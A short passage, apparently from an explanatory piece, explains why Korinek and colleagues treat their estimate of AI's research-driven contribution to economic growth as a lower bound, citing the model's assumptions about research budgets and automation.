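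Korinek and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, partly because of how they model research. In their model, AI raises the research budget only by raising GDP and does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so it helps scientists no more than it helps the average business. The model also assumes that new ideas do not speed up the automation of further tasks. If AI is better at research than at most other work, or if it helps to build its successors, the contribution from research could be much larger and come sooner.
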